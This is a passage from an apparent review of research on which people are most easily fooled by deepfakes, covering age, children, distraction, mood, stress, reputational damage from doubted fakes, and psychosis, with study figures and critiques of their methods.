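Not every study finds a decline. Nas and de Kleijn found no link between age and detection (r = 0.102), but this is weak evidence about old age because their participants averaged 20 years old, with a standard deviation of 2.9 years. At the rate Kim and Kim found on computers, an age difference of 2.9 years would change accuracy by less than one percentage point. An overview cited by Washburn and colleagues also found no consistent relationship between age and how well people detect deepfake videos, but some of the studies it covered included few older people.

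*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* reports the opposite result. Among people who had been warned, the chance of identifying the deepfake was 3.3 points higher for each additional ten years of age. There was only one deepfake to find, so the result may be peculiar to that clip. Older viewers may also have taken the warning more seriously.

Within any age group, some people are much better than others at detecting deepfakes. In *The Social Iowa Gambling Task*, Frei, Lighthall and colleagues (2026) had younger and older adults play a gambling game in which a trustworthy-looking face sometimes accompanied a bad choice. People who made better choices in the game were also better at telling deepfake faces from real ones, and the link was equally strong in both age groups. A short test of this kind might therefore identify vulnerable people more accurately than age does. However,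 only 149 people did the deepfake task, and nobody has yet shown that the game predicts who falls for a deepfake outside the laboratory.

### Is it ageing, or something else?

All of these studies compared people of different ages at about the same time, so the older participants also came from an earlier generation and may have had less practice with filters, games and generated pictures. To separate ageing from generation, researchers could show the same images to 65-year-olds now and to a new group of 65-year-olds in ten years. If the second group did much better, experience would probably matter more than ageing.

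Kim and Kim's data suggest that experience has some role. Among phone users, self-rated exposure to AI images and confidence in detecting them together accounted for about a fifth of the age-related decline, and confidence accounted for most of that. But participants gave these ratings after the test, so those who found it difficult may have reported low confidence for that reason. The data cannot show that greater confidence would make anyone more accurate.

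A difference between men and women is also hard to attribute to ageing alone. Among phone users in their sixties, women scored 16 points lower than men, while there was no such gap among younger adults. Women in their fifties were on average almost 13 points less accurate than women in their forties. Ageing of the eyes or brain seems unlikely to cause such a sharp drop in one sex. Differences in experience with AI or in who took the test are more likely causes. Kim and Kim recruited people through online communities and social media and offered a humorous title as the reward, so the 60-year-olds who took part may be unlike most people of that age.

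Participants chose their own devices, which raises a similar problem. A small screen could hide the odd skin texture that shows a portrait is synthetic, and this would affect people with weaker eyesight most. But few older people used a computer, and those who did may have been unusually skilled, which would make the decline with age among computer users look too small.

Washburn and colleagues provide better evidence on these points because everyone in their study saw the faces on the same equipment, and they excluded people with uncorrected sight or hearing problems. Older participants were still more inclined than younger ones to find generated faces more real than photographs, although they had nearly two more years of education on average. Small phones and uncorrected poor eyesight may therefore add to the age difference in judging faces, but they are not its only cause. The older group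 scored much lower on tests of speed, reasoning and memory, which might explain part of the difference.

Hearing loss is a more serious rival explanation for voices. It is common in old age and usually affects high-pitched sounds first, so it could hide faint artificial noises in a cloned voice. Meini and Rosola mention the possibility that older adults are also less accurate at recognising emotion from tone of voice. A clone that sounds oddly calm while begging for help might then arouse less suspicion. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by measuring participants' hearing and amplifying the clips for those who need it. If older listeners still did worse, hearing loss alone could not be the reason.

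Knowing that deepfakes exist is not enough to close the age gap. In a survey cited by Washburn and colleagues, 39% of people aged 65 and over had never heard of deepfakes, but self-rated familiarity with synthetic media made no difference in the coin-toss study. Awareness might still lead an older person to ring a relative back before sending money, but detection tests do not measure this behaviour.

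### Children and adolescents

Children's difficulty with source monitoring depends on which sources they have to tell apart. In experiments that Mary Ann Foley, Marcia Johnson and colleagues ran in the 1980s, six-year-olds remembered about as well as adults whether they or another person had done something, but were worse at distinguishing what they had done from what they had only imagined doing. Stephen Lindsay, Johnson and Paul Kwon later found that young children are also more likely than adults to confuse sources that resemble each other. A young child who learns that a clip is fake may therefore soon confuse it with real news.

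Fabricated pictures can affect children's memories much as they affect adults'. In *A photo, a suggestion, a false memory* (2008), Deryn Strange, Harlene Hayne and Maryanne Garry extended the doctored-photograph method to children, and some of the children came to report events that had never happened to them.

Kathryn Segovia and Jeremy Bailenson (2009), in *Virtually True*, used virtual reality, which is closer to today's synthetic video. They told 55 preschool and primary school children about events that had not happened. Some children then sat idle, some imagined the event, some watched a virtual figure of another child act it out, and some watched a virtual figure of themselves do so. Primary school children who had imagined the event or watched themselves formed more false memories than those who had sat idle. Preschool children formed them about equally often in all four conditions.

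For the younger children, the suggestion alone may have been enough. For the older ones, both seeing themselves in virtual reality and simply imagining the event had an effect. With 55 children split across two age groups and four conditions, each cell had only about seven, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

Detection may follow a different pattern. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, Doss, Mondschein and colleagues (2023) showed short videos about climate change to several groups in the United States, including 805 middle school students, usually aged 11 to 14. Each participant saw four speakers. Some videos were genuine, and others were deepfakes in which the speaker appeared to argue against their real views. Participants could answer "cannot tell", which did not count as correct.

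| Group | Right about genuine videos | Right about deepfakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school students | 50% | 58% | 54% |
| Students at Carnegie Mellon University | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Adults | 57% | 46% | 52% |

Doss and colleagues describe adults as more vulnerable than students, but the middle school students did better than adults only on the deepfakes. They correctly identified 12 percentage points more of the deepfakes and 7 points fewer of the genuine videos, so their average was almost the same as the adults'. Most of the difference therefore seems to reflect a greater tendency to call videos fake rather than a better ability to tell them apart. The university students did better on both kinds of video, but they attended Carnegie Mellon, which is known for computer science, so they are hardly typical of young adults.

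The children also relied less on what the speakers were likely to say. Among school principals, those who said they had considered a speaker's known views were 22 points more likely to recognise a deepfake. Considering those views did not help middle school students, perhaps because they knew less about the speakers. But students who said they had examined facial features were 20 points more likely to recognise one. Children who depend on visible flaws will lose that advantage as the flaws disappear, whereas adults can still judge whether a statement fits the person.

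*Differential Vulnerability to AI-Generated Images* (2026) compares children with older adults directly. This comparison can help teachers and carers decide whom to support, but it can't separate the effects of development, ageing and generation because the two groups differ in all three.

This research does not cover adolescents between about 15 and 17. Doss and colleagues tested younger students, Washburn and colleagues started at 18, and Kim and Kim excluded everyone under 20. Even for the middle school students, the evidence covers only judgements made while viewing, not whether they would remember a month later which videos were fake or recognise a clone of a classmate's voice as fake. Adolescents are also likely to meet deepfakes of people they know, and a fake of a classmate could spread through a school before anyone checks it. The climate videos provide little evidence about that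 situation because they showed public figures whom many students had probably never heard of.

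## Do distraction and mental load make people easier to fool?

Unlike age, distraction can change from one minute to the next, and it can affect anyone. Someone who watches the mayor's confession while cooking dinner is under mental load, because cooking uses some of their attention and working memory (the small store that holds information for a few seconds while a person uses it). Load weakens people's memory for where information came from. There is less evidence that it also makes fakes harder to spot. One experiment found that people under load were modestly worse at spotting face-swap videos, and another found no clear decline with cloned voices.

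### What load does to memory

Psychologists usually create mental load by giving people a second task. A second task during learning leaves less attention for linking content to its source, and one during the memory test leaves less for slowly checking where a memory came from. In both cases people may have to rely on a feeling of familiarity, which is easy to misread. *The more “mental miles” traveled during daydreaming task, the greater one's susceptibility* describes a ticket agent who, after a robbery, picked a sailor out of a police line-up because he looked familiar. The sailor had not been at the station that night, but the agent had served him several times before.

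Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, produced a similar error with names. They had 40 students read aloud the names of 40 people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of the students also listened for three odd numbers in a row in a stream of digits. The researchers then told everyone that none of the names they had read was famous, and asked them to judge which names were famous on a longer list that mixed those names with new ones. Students who remembered reading a name could reject it, but those who found it familiar and had forgotten reading it might judge it famous.

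In another experiment, 32 students read the names without distraction, and half of them did the digit task while judging fame. The table shows how often students called non-famous people famous.

| When the digit task came | Group | Names already read | New names |
|---|---|---|---|
| During reading | Undistracted | 19% | 31% |
| During reading | Distracted | 27% | 17% |
| During the fame test | Undistracted | 13% | 18% |
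| During the fame test | Distracted | 28% | 14% |

Distracted students were more likely to call a name famous if they had read it earlier, no matter which stage the distraction came at, whereas undistracted students were less likely to.

For the first of these experiments, a short calculation separates recognition from familiarity. If students reject every name they recognise from the first list, then

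chance of error = (1 − *R*) × *F*

where *R* is the chance of recognising a name and *F* is the chance that an unrecognised one seems famous. On a separate test, undistracted students recognised 63% of the names and distracted students 30%. Jacoby and colleagues estimated *F* at 0.51 and 0.39, which gives

undistracted: (1 − 0.63) × 0.51 ≈ 0.19

distracted: (1 − 0.30) × 0.39 ≈ 0.27

In both groups, familiarity (*F*) was 20 percentage points higher for names the students had read than for new ones. Distraction halved recognition but did not reduce this added familiarity.

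Distracted students had a lower *F* because they became more cautious about every name, including those of famous people (they accepted 49% of these, compared with 62% in the other group). Without that caution, they would have called about 36% of the old names famous. General suspicion reduced this error but also made students reject more of the famous names, just as it makes people reject genuine items in detection tests.

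A viewer who half-watched the mayor's labelled video might similarly find the bribe familiar later without recalling the label. The viewer's task is harder in one respect, because a news feed mixes labelled and unlabelled clips and the viewer has to remember which kind this one was. The students only had to remember that a name came from the first list, since every name on it had the same status.

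In eyewitness experiments, people who were distracted while watching an event also tended to accept more misinformation about it afterwards. Someone who half-watched the mayor's real press conference may therefore be easier to mislead with an edited copy.

### Does load harm source memory more than item memory?

Prediction 4 was that distraction and mental load make people easier to fool. The false fame experiments cannot confirm this, because distraction also impaired people's ability to recognise names from a list, which is a form of item memory, and left only familiarity intact.

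Experiments that test whether distraction harms memory for single items and memory for which items went together have had mixed results, which seem to depend on the distracting task. Oscar-Strom and Guez (2021), in *A simulation of older adults’ associative memory deficit using structural process interference*, tested both kinds of memory in young adults. A task that required people to keep updating their working memory specifically harmed memory for the pairings. Judging whether numbers were odd or even, or doing a visuospatial task, harmed memory for both items and pairings. Greene, Martin and Naveh-Benjamin (2021), in *The Effects of Divided Attention at Encoding and at Retrieval*, note that some research has found that divided attention affects both equally.

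*Executive Resources and Item-Context Binding* reports an experiment on memory for the colour in which a word appeared. Participants remembered colours less well when they had to suppress a habitual response at the same time, but this effect concerned words whose meaning suggested a colour (as "banana" might suggest yellow). Distracted participants who could not remember the colour of such a word tended to guess the one that fitted its meaning. A viewer who has forgotten how a clip was labelled might likewise judge whether it was real by how well it fits what they expect of the person shown.

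Even if mental load weakens every part of a memory equally, with no special damage to the link between a video and its label, people may forget the label more often than the video. In the earlier example, a viewer stored five features of the video, including its label, and each had a 50% chance of lasting a month. If distraction cuts that chance to 30% for all five, the chance of recognising the video falls from 97% to 83%, but the chance of remembering the label falls from 50% to 30%.

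Mental load usually harms memory more during learning than during the test. In *Recollection-Based Retrieval Is Influenced by Contextual Variation at Encoding*, participants recognised 88% of studied items with full attention, 76% when distracted at the test and 64% when distracted while learning. Guez and Naveh-Benjamin (2013), in *The Asymmetrical Effects of Divided Attention on Encoding and Retrieval Processes*, suspect that part of this gap comes from the method. Distraction during learning affects what people retain for later, but researchers who distract people at the test usually measure only what those people can report at that moment.

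Jacoby and colleagues offer another reason why distraction during a memory test sometimes seems harmless. In many experiments, researchers tell people to remember, and people can do so despite the distracting task. Nobody told the students judging fame to think back to the first list, and distraction made them less likely to do so unprompted. Nobody tells a person scrolling past a story about the mayor to think back either, so ordinary memory tests may understate the effect of distraction in daily life.

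### Does load make fakes harder to spot?

*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly with cloned voices of four American and British newsreaders. Thirty people aged 20 to 36 judged 24 clips with no other task, and another 24 while watching a changing digit on a screen and pressing a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. The researchers varied which condition came first. Accuracy was 68% without the digit task and 66% with it, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.6).

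This result does not rule out harm from mental load. The digit task was light, since only 11 of the 30 participants found the voices easier to judge without it, while 13 saw no difference and 6 found them easier to judge with it. The sample was also small. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 4, so the study could have missed a modest harm. The result is also a weak guide to older listeners, since nobody over 36 took part.

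The researchers also consider that this kind of load may really have no effect. Tracking digits occupies working memory, whereas judging a voice may depend mainly on hearing. If so, a conversation in the same room might interfere with that judgment more than a silent task on a screen.

People's accuracy on cloned voices varied more under load, with the standard deviation rising from 0.17 to 0.24. Load may have hurt some people and helped others, leaving the average almost unchanged. But each person judged only about 12 clones in each condition, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 0.14, and the increase fell just short of statistical significance in a rough test. On genuine voices, the standard deviation fell from 0.19 to 0.14.

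The same people then judged eight clips with news footage that never showed the speaker, and their accuracy rose to 75%. Gohsen and colleagues suggest that a second stimulus can help people concentrate. But the footage always came last, after people had judged 48 clips of the same four voices, so practice may have helped. Accuracy had already risen from 65% in the first condition people did to 68% in the second, though that increase could be due to chance. With only eight clips, one lucky guess also raised a person's score by 12.5 points.

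Distraction did make face swaps harder to spot in a larger experiment by Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, reported in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility* (2024). They showed silent clips of faces to about 90 people in each of five conditions. The distracted group counted odd digits that appeared one at a time on the video. Other groups saw only two seconds of each clip, blurred clips, or a set in which a fifth of the clips were fake instead of half.

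| Condition | Fakes caught | Genuine clips called fake | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 73% | 28% | 1.29 | −0.01 |
| Distracted | 67% | 31% | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Two-second clips | 65% | 28% | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Blurred video | 66% | 40% | about 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Fakes rare | 55% | 16% | 1.19 | 0.48 |

(The d′ for blurred video is an estimate from the pooled percentages, because the paper's figure of 4.57 appears to be a misprint.)

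Distracted people were worse at telling real from fake (lower sensitivity), but they did not become noticeably more trusting (no clear change in response bias). Their overall accuracy was about 68%, compared with 73% in the ordinary test. Gohsen's experiment does not rule out a loss of that size, so the two results do not conflict.

Where people looked may explain the loss in accuracy as much as mental load does. The digits appeared on the video itself and could have drawn viewers' eyes away from a flaw in the face. The task was more like reading captions over a clip than worrying about work while watching it. The fakes also came from a 2019 collection and still had visible flaws. Distraction can't lower accuracy as much for newer fakes that even attentive viewers can barely detect.

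People often see short or blurred clips in the same circumstances that create mental load, though length and quality are separate factors. *FaceForensics++* (2019), an earlier study, tested 143 people, mostly computer science students, on still images, and their accuracy fell from 71% at high quality to 61% at low quality. Josephs and colleagues suggest that the effects could add up when a distracted person sees a few seconds of poor-quality video in a feed where most clips are genuine.

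Distraction reduced the accuracy of crowds less than that of individuals. The majority verdict on each video was right 84% of the time in the ordinary test and 80% when viewers were distracted.

### Scrolling, multitasking and tiredness

Josephs and colleagues point out that scrolling could hide flaws in the way a face moves, but they did not test this. Cooke and colleagues did not test a less distracting version of their feed-like survey, so it is unclear how much the format contributed to the near-chance results. They also suggest that people think less hard about what they see on phones, which might lower accuracy further.

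Slow answers are weak evidence of mental load. Liu (2026), in *Human Cognitive Processing Strategies in the Detection of AI-Generated Synthetic Media*, found that 57 students took an average of 32 seconds to judge a news article and 12 seconds to judge a video, with similar accuracy (72% and 74%). Liu interprets the longer times as a sign of greater mental load, but reading an article takes longer than watching a video. Liu acknowledges that the experiment neither varied load nor measured it directly.

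Tiredness may work differently from distraction. A tired person with nothing else to do can look at a video carefully but may not make the effort to check whether it makes sense. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) describes an experiment that tracked signs of drowsiness and distraction while people judged clips. Those signs stayed stable, so the experiment could not compare tired viewers with alert ones.

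Source monitoring theory implies that tired people should form weaker links between clips and labels, and more often skip the slow check of where a memory came from. To test the first effect separately, researchers could show people labelled clips after a normal night's sleep and after a short one, then test everyone's memory once they had rested. They could also test whether tiredness affects detection by asking sleep-deprived volunteers to judge whether unlabelled clips are real.

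### Do people with less working memory suffer more?

Distraction plausibly makes people with less mental capacity easier to fool than others, because the same second task leaves them less to spare. But neither Gohsen nor Josephs measured participants' capacity. Josephs and colleagues also excluded people who did very badly at counting digits, and some of those people may have been among those with the least capacity.

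People also differ in which task they neglect when they cannot do both. Jacoby and colleagues distracted 27 students during the fame test and excluded 11 of them for missing too many of the digit targets. The excluded students' fame judgements resembled those of undistracted students. They may have neglected the digits because they could not stop checking their memories. Jacoby had the same trouble when he tried the task. A person who stops answering messages when the mayor's confession comes on may likewise remember its label well, whatever their working memory capacity.

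A fair test would measure each person's capacity, then test them with and without a second task as mental load. To show that load makes people with low capacity especially vulnerable, the second task would have to reduce their accuracy, or their memory for labels, more than it reduced other people's. Doing worse than others in both conditions would not be enough to show this.

### How well does prediction 4 hold up?

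The evidence partly supports prediction 4. Distraction can weaken memory for context, and in the false fame experiments, distraction during either learning or the test made people more likely to be misled by familiarity. The more specific claim, that distraction harms source memory more than item memory, holds for some second tasks but not others. These experiments used words, names and similar material, so applying their results to synthetic media is an inference.

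In a decisive experiment, participants would watch a mix of genuine clips and clips labelled as fabricated, and half of them would do a demanding second task as they watched. A week later, researchers would ask them which clips they recognised and, separately, which had been labelled. Gohsen and Josephs distracted viewers but did not test their memory. Jacoby and colleagues tested memory under load, but they used names instead of clips and did not wait a week. Zindulka and colleagues waited about a week before testing people's memory of working with a chatbot, but did not vary distraction.

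If distracted viewers recognised nearly as many clips as undistracted viewers but remembered far fewer labels, prediction 4 would hold for synthetic media. The researchers would also need to know that distracted viewers had noticed the labels. Asking about the labels straight away could strengthen people's memory of them, so a separate group should answer that question and skip the later test.

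## Do mood and strong emotion make people easier to fool?

A mildly sad mood sometimes protects people against false suggestions, but most experiments on mood and misleading information have found no effect. Anger may make people easier to mislead. Deepfakes can damage a politician's reputation even when viewers doubt that they are genuine.

Mood is easy to confuse with two other influences. Suppose a woman comes home gloomy after a bad day at work and then watches the mayor's fabricated confession:

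- Her mood is the gloom, which began before the video and has nothing to do with the mayor.
- The video arouses an emotion, anger at the mayor. An emotion is about something in particular, rises quickly, does not last long and is often intense, as Schwarz and Clore (2007) explain.
- She relies on feeling if she takes her anger as a sign that the confession is genuine.

### Mood and word lists

Storbeck and Clore (2005), in *With Sadness Comes Accuracy; With Happiness, False Memory*, tested 100 students with lists of related words. One group first listened to eight minutes of Mozart to cheer them up, another to eight minutes of Mahler to make them sad, and a third heard no music. The students then saw 36 lists of 15 words, each word for a quarter of a second, and wrote down what they remembered after each list. A list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream" might lead them to add "sleep", which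 was not on it.

The sad group falsely recalled fewer of these missing words than the other two groups. The published statistics imply a gap of about g = 0.64 between the happy and sad groups, and 0.62 between the no-music and sad groups. All three groups correctly recalled 40% of the real words, so the sad students had not simply written less. The happy and no-music groups made about the same number of false recalls, so sadness seems to have reduced false memories without happiness adding any. But Storbeck and Clore point out that people who hear no music are often fairly cheerful anyway.

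One explanation is that mood changes how people take in information. According to Storbeck (2013), a good mood makes people feel that their current way of thinking is working, so they keep connecting new items with each other and with what they know. A bad mood makes them doubt their way of thinking, and they pay more attention to each item separately. A student who studies "bed" and "pillow" one at a time is less likely to think of "sleep".

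Sad students might instead have thought of "sleep" and correctly rejected it, which would be better source monitoring. To test this, Storbeck and Clore asked 119 other students to also write down related words that had only come to mind, and to tick those words. If sad students had rejected more of the missing words, they should have ticked more of them. They ticked 20%, compared with 17% in the happy group, and the researchers concluded that sadness had kept the words from coming to mind. The evidence for this is weak, because a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from −5 to 11 percentage points. A difference of 11 points would be enough to explain most of the gap in false recall.

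The researchers also excluded students whose mood at the end of the session did not match the music they had heard. In the second experiment, this removed 12 of 43 students from the happy group and 17 of 41 from the sad group. Those who remained in the sad group may have been gloomier or more careful to begin with, so the music may not have caused the whole difference.

### Mood and misleading questions

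An experiment on eyewitnesses comes closer to the deepfake case. In *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust*, Forgas describes how he, Laham and Vargas staged an incident between a lecturer and a female intruder in front of a class. A week later, they put the students in a good or bad mood and asked them misleading questions, such as whether they had seen the intruder in the brown coat, when there was no brown coat. Students in a bad mood were almost immune to the false details. They were also better at telling true details from false ones, so they had not merely become more reluctant to say "yes".

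Few other studies have found that negative moods protect people in this way. *A systematic review of the relationship between emotion and susceptibility to misinformation* (Sharma, Wade and Jobson, 2022) covered 39 studies, ten of which measured participants' mood or similar feelings. Six of those ten found no effect on how much misinformation people accepted. Two, including the one by Forgas and colleagues, linked negative feelings to accepting less, and two linked them to accepting more. The methods differed too much for the reviewers to pool the results, and counting studies this way can't show whether there is a small effect or none. Most participants were students aged about 20.

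The findings may differ partly because the researchers varied mood at different times. Zhang, Gross and Hayne (2020), in *The Effects of Mood on Eyewitness Memory*, varied people's mood while they witnessed the original event, and found no effect on true or false memories. Forgas varied it later, when people encountered the false details. If timing is the reason, a viewer's mood when watching an edited copy of the mayor's press conference would matter more than their mood at the press conference itself.

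Sadness can also make it harder to remember. In *Eyewitness memory*, a study of an unemotional event, a negative mood while watching did not reduce the number of correct details people recalled, but a negative mood while remembering impaired recall. The pleasantness of a mood may not matter at that stage, though. *Arousal—But Not Valence—Reduces False Memories at Retrieval* reports an experiment that changed people's mood just before a memory test. People who were more stirred up had fewer false memories, whether their mood was good or bad.

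Happiness seems to make people more willing to accept that something happened. Levine and Bluck describe an experiment in which people learned about everyday activities such as eating at a restaurant. Happy participants were more likely than sad ones to "recognise" typical details, such as a hostess putting menus on the table, whether or not the researchers had presented them. *When the Red Sox shocked the Yankees* describes a similar pattern for a real event, the verdict in the O. J. Simpson trial. People who were happy about the verdict were no better at telling true details from false ones than people who were unhappy about it, but they thought their memories were more vivid and accepted suggested details more readily.

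Anger, sadness and anxiety can have different effects. Sharma and colleagues describe two experiments on anger. In the first, anger made people more susceptible to misinformation but did not affect their memory for the source of true details. In the second, anger had no effect, but sad participants were more confident in their wrong answers to misleading questions. In a study of political misinformation, angry people held stronger false beliefs than calm people when the false claim came from their own party, and anxious people did so when it came from the other party. Corrections removed both differences.

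### Are sad people better at spotting deception?

Forgas also describes an experiment in which people watched a film that improved or lowered their mood, then judged video clips of speakers denying a theft. Half the speakers were lying, and all had been promised free cinema tickets if viewers believed them. Only viewers in a negative mood distinguished the liars from the truthful speakers better than chance.

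This resembles deepfake detection more than the word lists do, because viewers judged each recording as they watched it. But a liar's behaviour may give him away, whereas the flaws in a fabricated video may be in the lip movements or the lighting, and a cloned voice may have no visible speaker. Forgas is also summarising his own laboratory's work, so replications by other groups would carry more weight.

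Greater distrust could explain some of his other results. Sad viewers rated actors' facial expressions as less genuine than happy viewers did, whether the expressions were positive, neutral or negative. Researchers could test whether sadness improves sensitivity (d′) to synthetic media or only shifts response bias (c) by putting people in a sad, happy or neutral mood and then showing them equal numbers of genuine and fabricated clips. The analysis should include everyone, even those whose mood did not change as intended.

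### What people remember of an emotional recording

Bookbinder and Brainerd's *Emotion and false memory* (2016) reviews experiments on false memories that arose spontaneously or that researchers implanted. Negative content increased false memories, but a passing negative mood reduced them. Lasting low mood, as in depression, was associated with more false memories. A shocking video could therefore distort the memory of a viewer whose temporary bad mood would otherwise have offered some protection.

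Bookbinder and Brainerd explain the difference through fuzzy-trace theory, arguing that emotional content mainly affects memory for gist, while mood mainly affects memory for exact detail. Storbeck and Clore used the same theory but concluded that sadness had weakened their students' memory for gist and left memory for detail unchanged, because the sad students recalled as many real words as the others.

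The two accounts make different predictions about labelled deepfakes. If sadness strengthens memory for detail, a sad viewer should be more likely to remember the label "AI-generated" on the mayor's video. If sadness only weakens gist, the viewer should be less likely to add things the video never showed, such as an envelope of cash, but no better at remembering the label.

Strong emotion could also cause people to miss the label. *Emotion and False Memory*, a review by Kaplan and colleagues, explains that feelings such as hope and fear narrow attention to whatever is central to a person's goals. This can weaken memory for other details and leave people open to misinformation about them. A viewer who fears losing her home to the mayor's building scheme may concentrate on the bribe and overlook a small label in the corner. But if she wants to know whether the confession is true, the label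 is central to her goal, and emotion might make her more likely to notice it.

Evidence that emotion weakens source memory is mixed. Ventura-Bort notes that single emotional events are often easier to remember than neutral ones, but that the effect on memory for source details is less clear. Sharma and colleagues tentatively conclude that emotion does not affect source memory, though only six of their studies measured it. They also found that in nine of 15 studies, whether the material was pleasant or unpleasant made no difference to how much misinformation people accepted. In three studies, however, people who saw negative pictures were especially likely to accept a major false detail, such as a person or object that had not been there.

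Emotion may cause some errors by making people readier to say "yes, I saw that". The abstract reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Emotion Makes Memory Unreliable* (2017) notes that people falsely recognise emotional material more often, and that several studies found that emotion affected this response bias more than accuracy. Results may also conflict partly because researchers vary the pleasantness and intensity of their material in different ways, according to *Contradictory findings in the study of emotional false memory*.

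Dwelling on one's feelings about an event may do more to create false memories than the event's emotional content does. Sharma and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who imagined their own emotional reactions to a falsely suggested event formed more false memories than people who imagined a character's reactions. Thinking about emotional details, such as embarrassment at a fall, also had more effect than thinking about how hard someone fell. A viewer who broods over a mayor's betrayal in a fake video might likewise remember more than the video contained, although the participants in this experiment had not watched a deepfake.

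### Stress and urgency

A fraudster who clones a young man's voice might ring his grandmother, say there has been an accident and ask for money within the hour. The fraudster wants to frighten her and leave her no time to check.

Laboratory stress sometimes protects people against misinformation. Sharma and colleagues found five studies that measured cortisol, a stress hormone. In one, participants who were stressed the day after witnessing an event, just before receiving misleading information, accepted less of it than unstressed participants. Two other studies found some protection, one found no effect, and one found that people whose cortisol rose recalled more misinformation. Where stress protected people, at least a day passed before the memory test. Studies of anxiety were also divided, with three linking it to accepting less misinformation and four to accepting more or being more suggestible.

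These results provide little guidance about the telephone call. The grandmother has to judge a voice within minutes, while the experiments tested memory for an event witnessed earlier. Laboratory stress is also moderate, and a threat to a grandchild may be far more intense. In two of the studies, people with a stronger cortisol response were more susceptible, so these results may not extend to severe stress.

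Research on attention suggests that fear could help the caller, because a grandmother concentrating on the accident may not notice that the number is unfamiliar or that the story does not fit with her grandson's plans for the day. Source monitoring theory also predicts that people short of time will rely on quick judgements instead of checking. Both ideas are extrapolations from memory research. To test them, researchers could have people judge genuine and cloned voices delivering calm or distressed messages, with and without a deadline. They should also record whether each person offered to ring back.

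### Does a strong feeling make something seem real?

Makowski and colleagues cite research by Martel and others that links emotion to greater belief in false news, and a study in which people who felt more aroused by an image were more likely to judge it real. Belief can also affect emotion. In other experiments cited by Makowski and colleagues, people reacted less strongly to emotional scenes when they believed that actors had staged them. A viewer may therefore be calm because she has already recognised a deepfake.

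They theorize that mild or moderate emotion makes an experience seem more real, but that overwhelming emotion can make people deny it ("it cannot be real") to protect themselves. If so, a moderately upsetting deepfake could be more convincing than a horrifying one. Their experiment could test only the part about mild or moderate emotion, because all the faces had neutral expressions.

Participants first rated the faces for attractiveness, before they knew that any might be artificial. They then saw each face again for half a second and judged whether it was real. All the faces were real, but participants called 44% of them fake on average. Men were more likely to judge a face real if they found it attractive, and women if they found it either attractive or unattractive.

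Attractiveness had little influence, as the statistical model explained about 2% of the variation in judgements. The women's result is also less certain than the men's. The analysis included only faces of the sex each participant was attracted to, and the set contained 89 women's faces but only 20 men's, so heterosexual women contributed relatively few judgements. The curved pattern for women (p = 0.011) also narrowly missed the p < 0.01 threshold the researchers had chosen for results they would emphasise.

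The experiment included no generated faces, so it measured response bias but not sensitivity. A man might be slightly more likely to believe that an attractive profile picture on a dating site is real, but the experiment cannot show that he would be worse at telling generated portraits from photographs. Makowski and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people judged the more attractive artificial faces to be *less* real.

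Liking someone may matter more than finding them attractive. *Wer eine Person mag, erkennt deren politischen Deepfake schlechter* (Wannenmacher, 2026) describes a study in which people who liked a politician were worse at recognising a deepfake of that politician. This correlation does not show that liking the politician caused the errors.

People also take information to be true partly because it is easy to process. In another experiment Forgas describes, participants judged 30 obscure claims, half of them true, such as that horseshoe crabs have copper in their blood. They were more likely to believe claims in high-contrast, easy-to-read text, but not when they were in a negative mood. A sharp, smoothly edited deepfake might seem more credible for the same reason, though the experiment used only written statements.

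### Damage from deepfakes that viewers doubt

A deepfake can damage a politician's reputation without convincing many people that it is real. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Participants watched either a genuine political speech or a deepfake, and answered questions three times over about a week in 2021. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had stormed the Capitol. In the Dutch deepfake, Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, seemed to give an extreme speech against immigrants.

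Viewers found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, perhaps partly because opponents had less room to lower their ratings. The videos did not change viewers' political beliefs. For example, Americans who watched the Pelosi deepfake did not become more sympathetic to the riot. Watching it twice damaged her reputation further but did not make the video more believable.

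Even though average belief in the video was low, a minority who believed it could have caused the drop in average opinion of Pelosi, rather than the people who recognised the fake. But fact-checks reduced belief without repairing either politician's reputation, which is hard to explain if only believers thought less of them. Fact-checks did reduce the harm in another experiment, *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (2025). Viewers may have kept a bad feeling about Pelosi after rejecting the words that caused it. They may also have reasoned that she must have done something to inspire the fake.

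An earlier experiment also found that belief and damage don't always go together. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) tested 1,187 people in the same two countries with deepfakes of a prominent Democrat. Viewers found a deepfake with plausible content much more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones did more damage to the politician. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking found the deepfakes less credible. Their skepticism may not protect the politician's reputation, though, because damage depended only weakly on belief.

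PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an Irish experiment that presented invented stories about two politicians, Simon Harris and Mary Lou McDonald, as audio, video or text. The deepfakes could fool voters, but plain text may have fooled them just as well. If the same is true of damage to reputations, that damage may come mainly from the accusation, whatever form it takes.

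In the Pelosi and Buma experiment, most of the damage had faded by the end of the week, whereas a "sleeper effect" would have made it grow. But the statements were so out of character that viewers could still have recognised them as false after forgetting everything else about the video. The deepfakes also had small visual glitches and used voice actors. A more plausible deepfake would better test whether damage grows with time, because viewers who forgot that it was fake would have less reason to reject it.

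## Are people with psychosis or other clinical conditions more vulnerable?

We know of no study that has tested whether people with psychosis are worse than others at spotting deepfakes. On average, people with psychosis do worse on source monitoring tests, especially when they have to identify something they only imagined. But believing a deepfake is a different mistake, because the person did see or hear the recording. Psychosis may still raise the risk indirectly, for example if people forget a clip's label or remember things it never showed.

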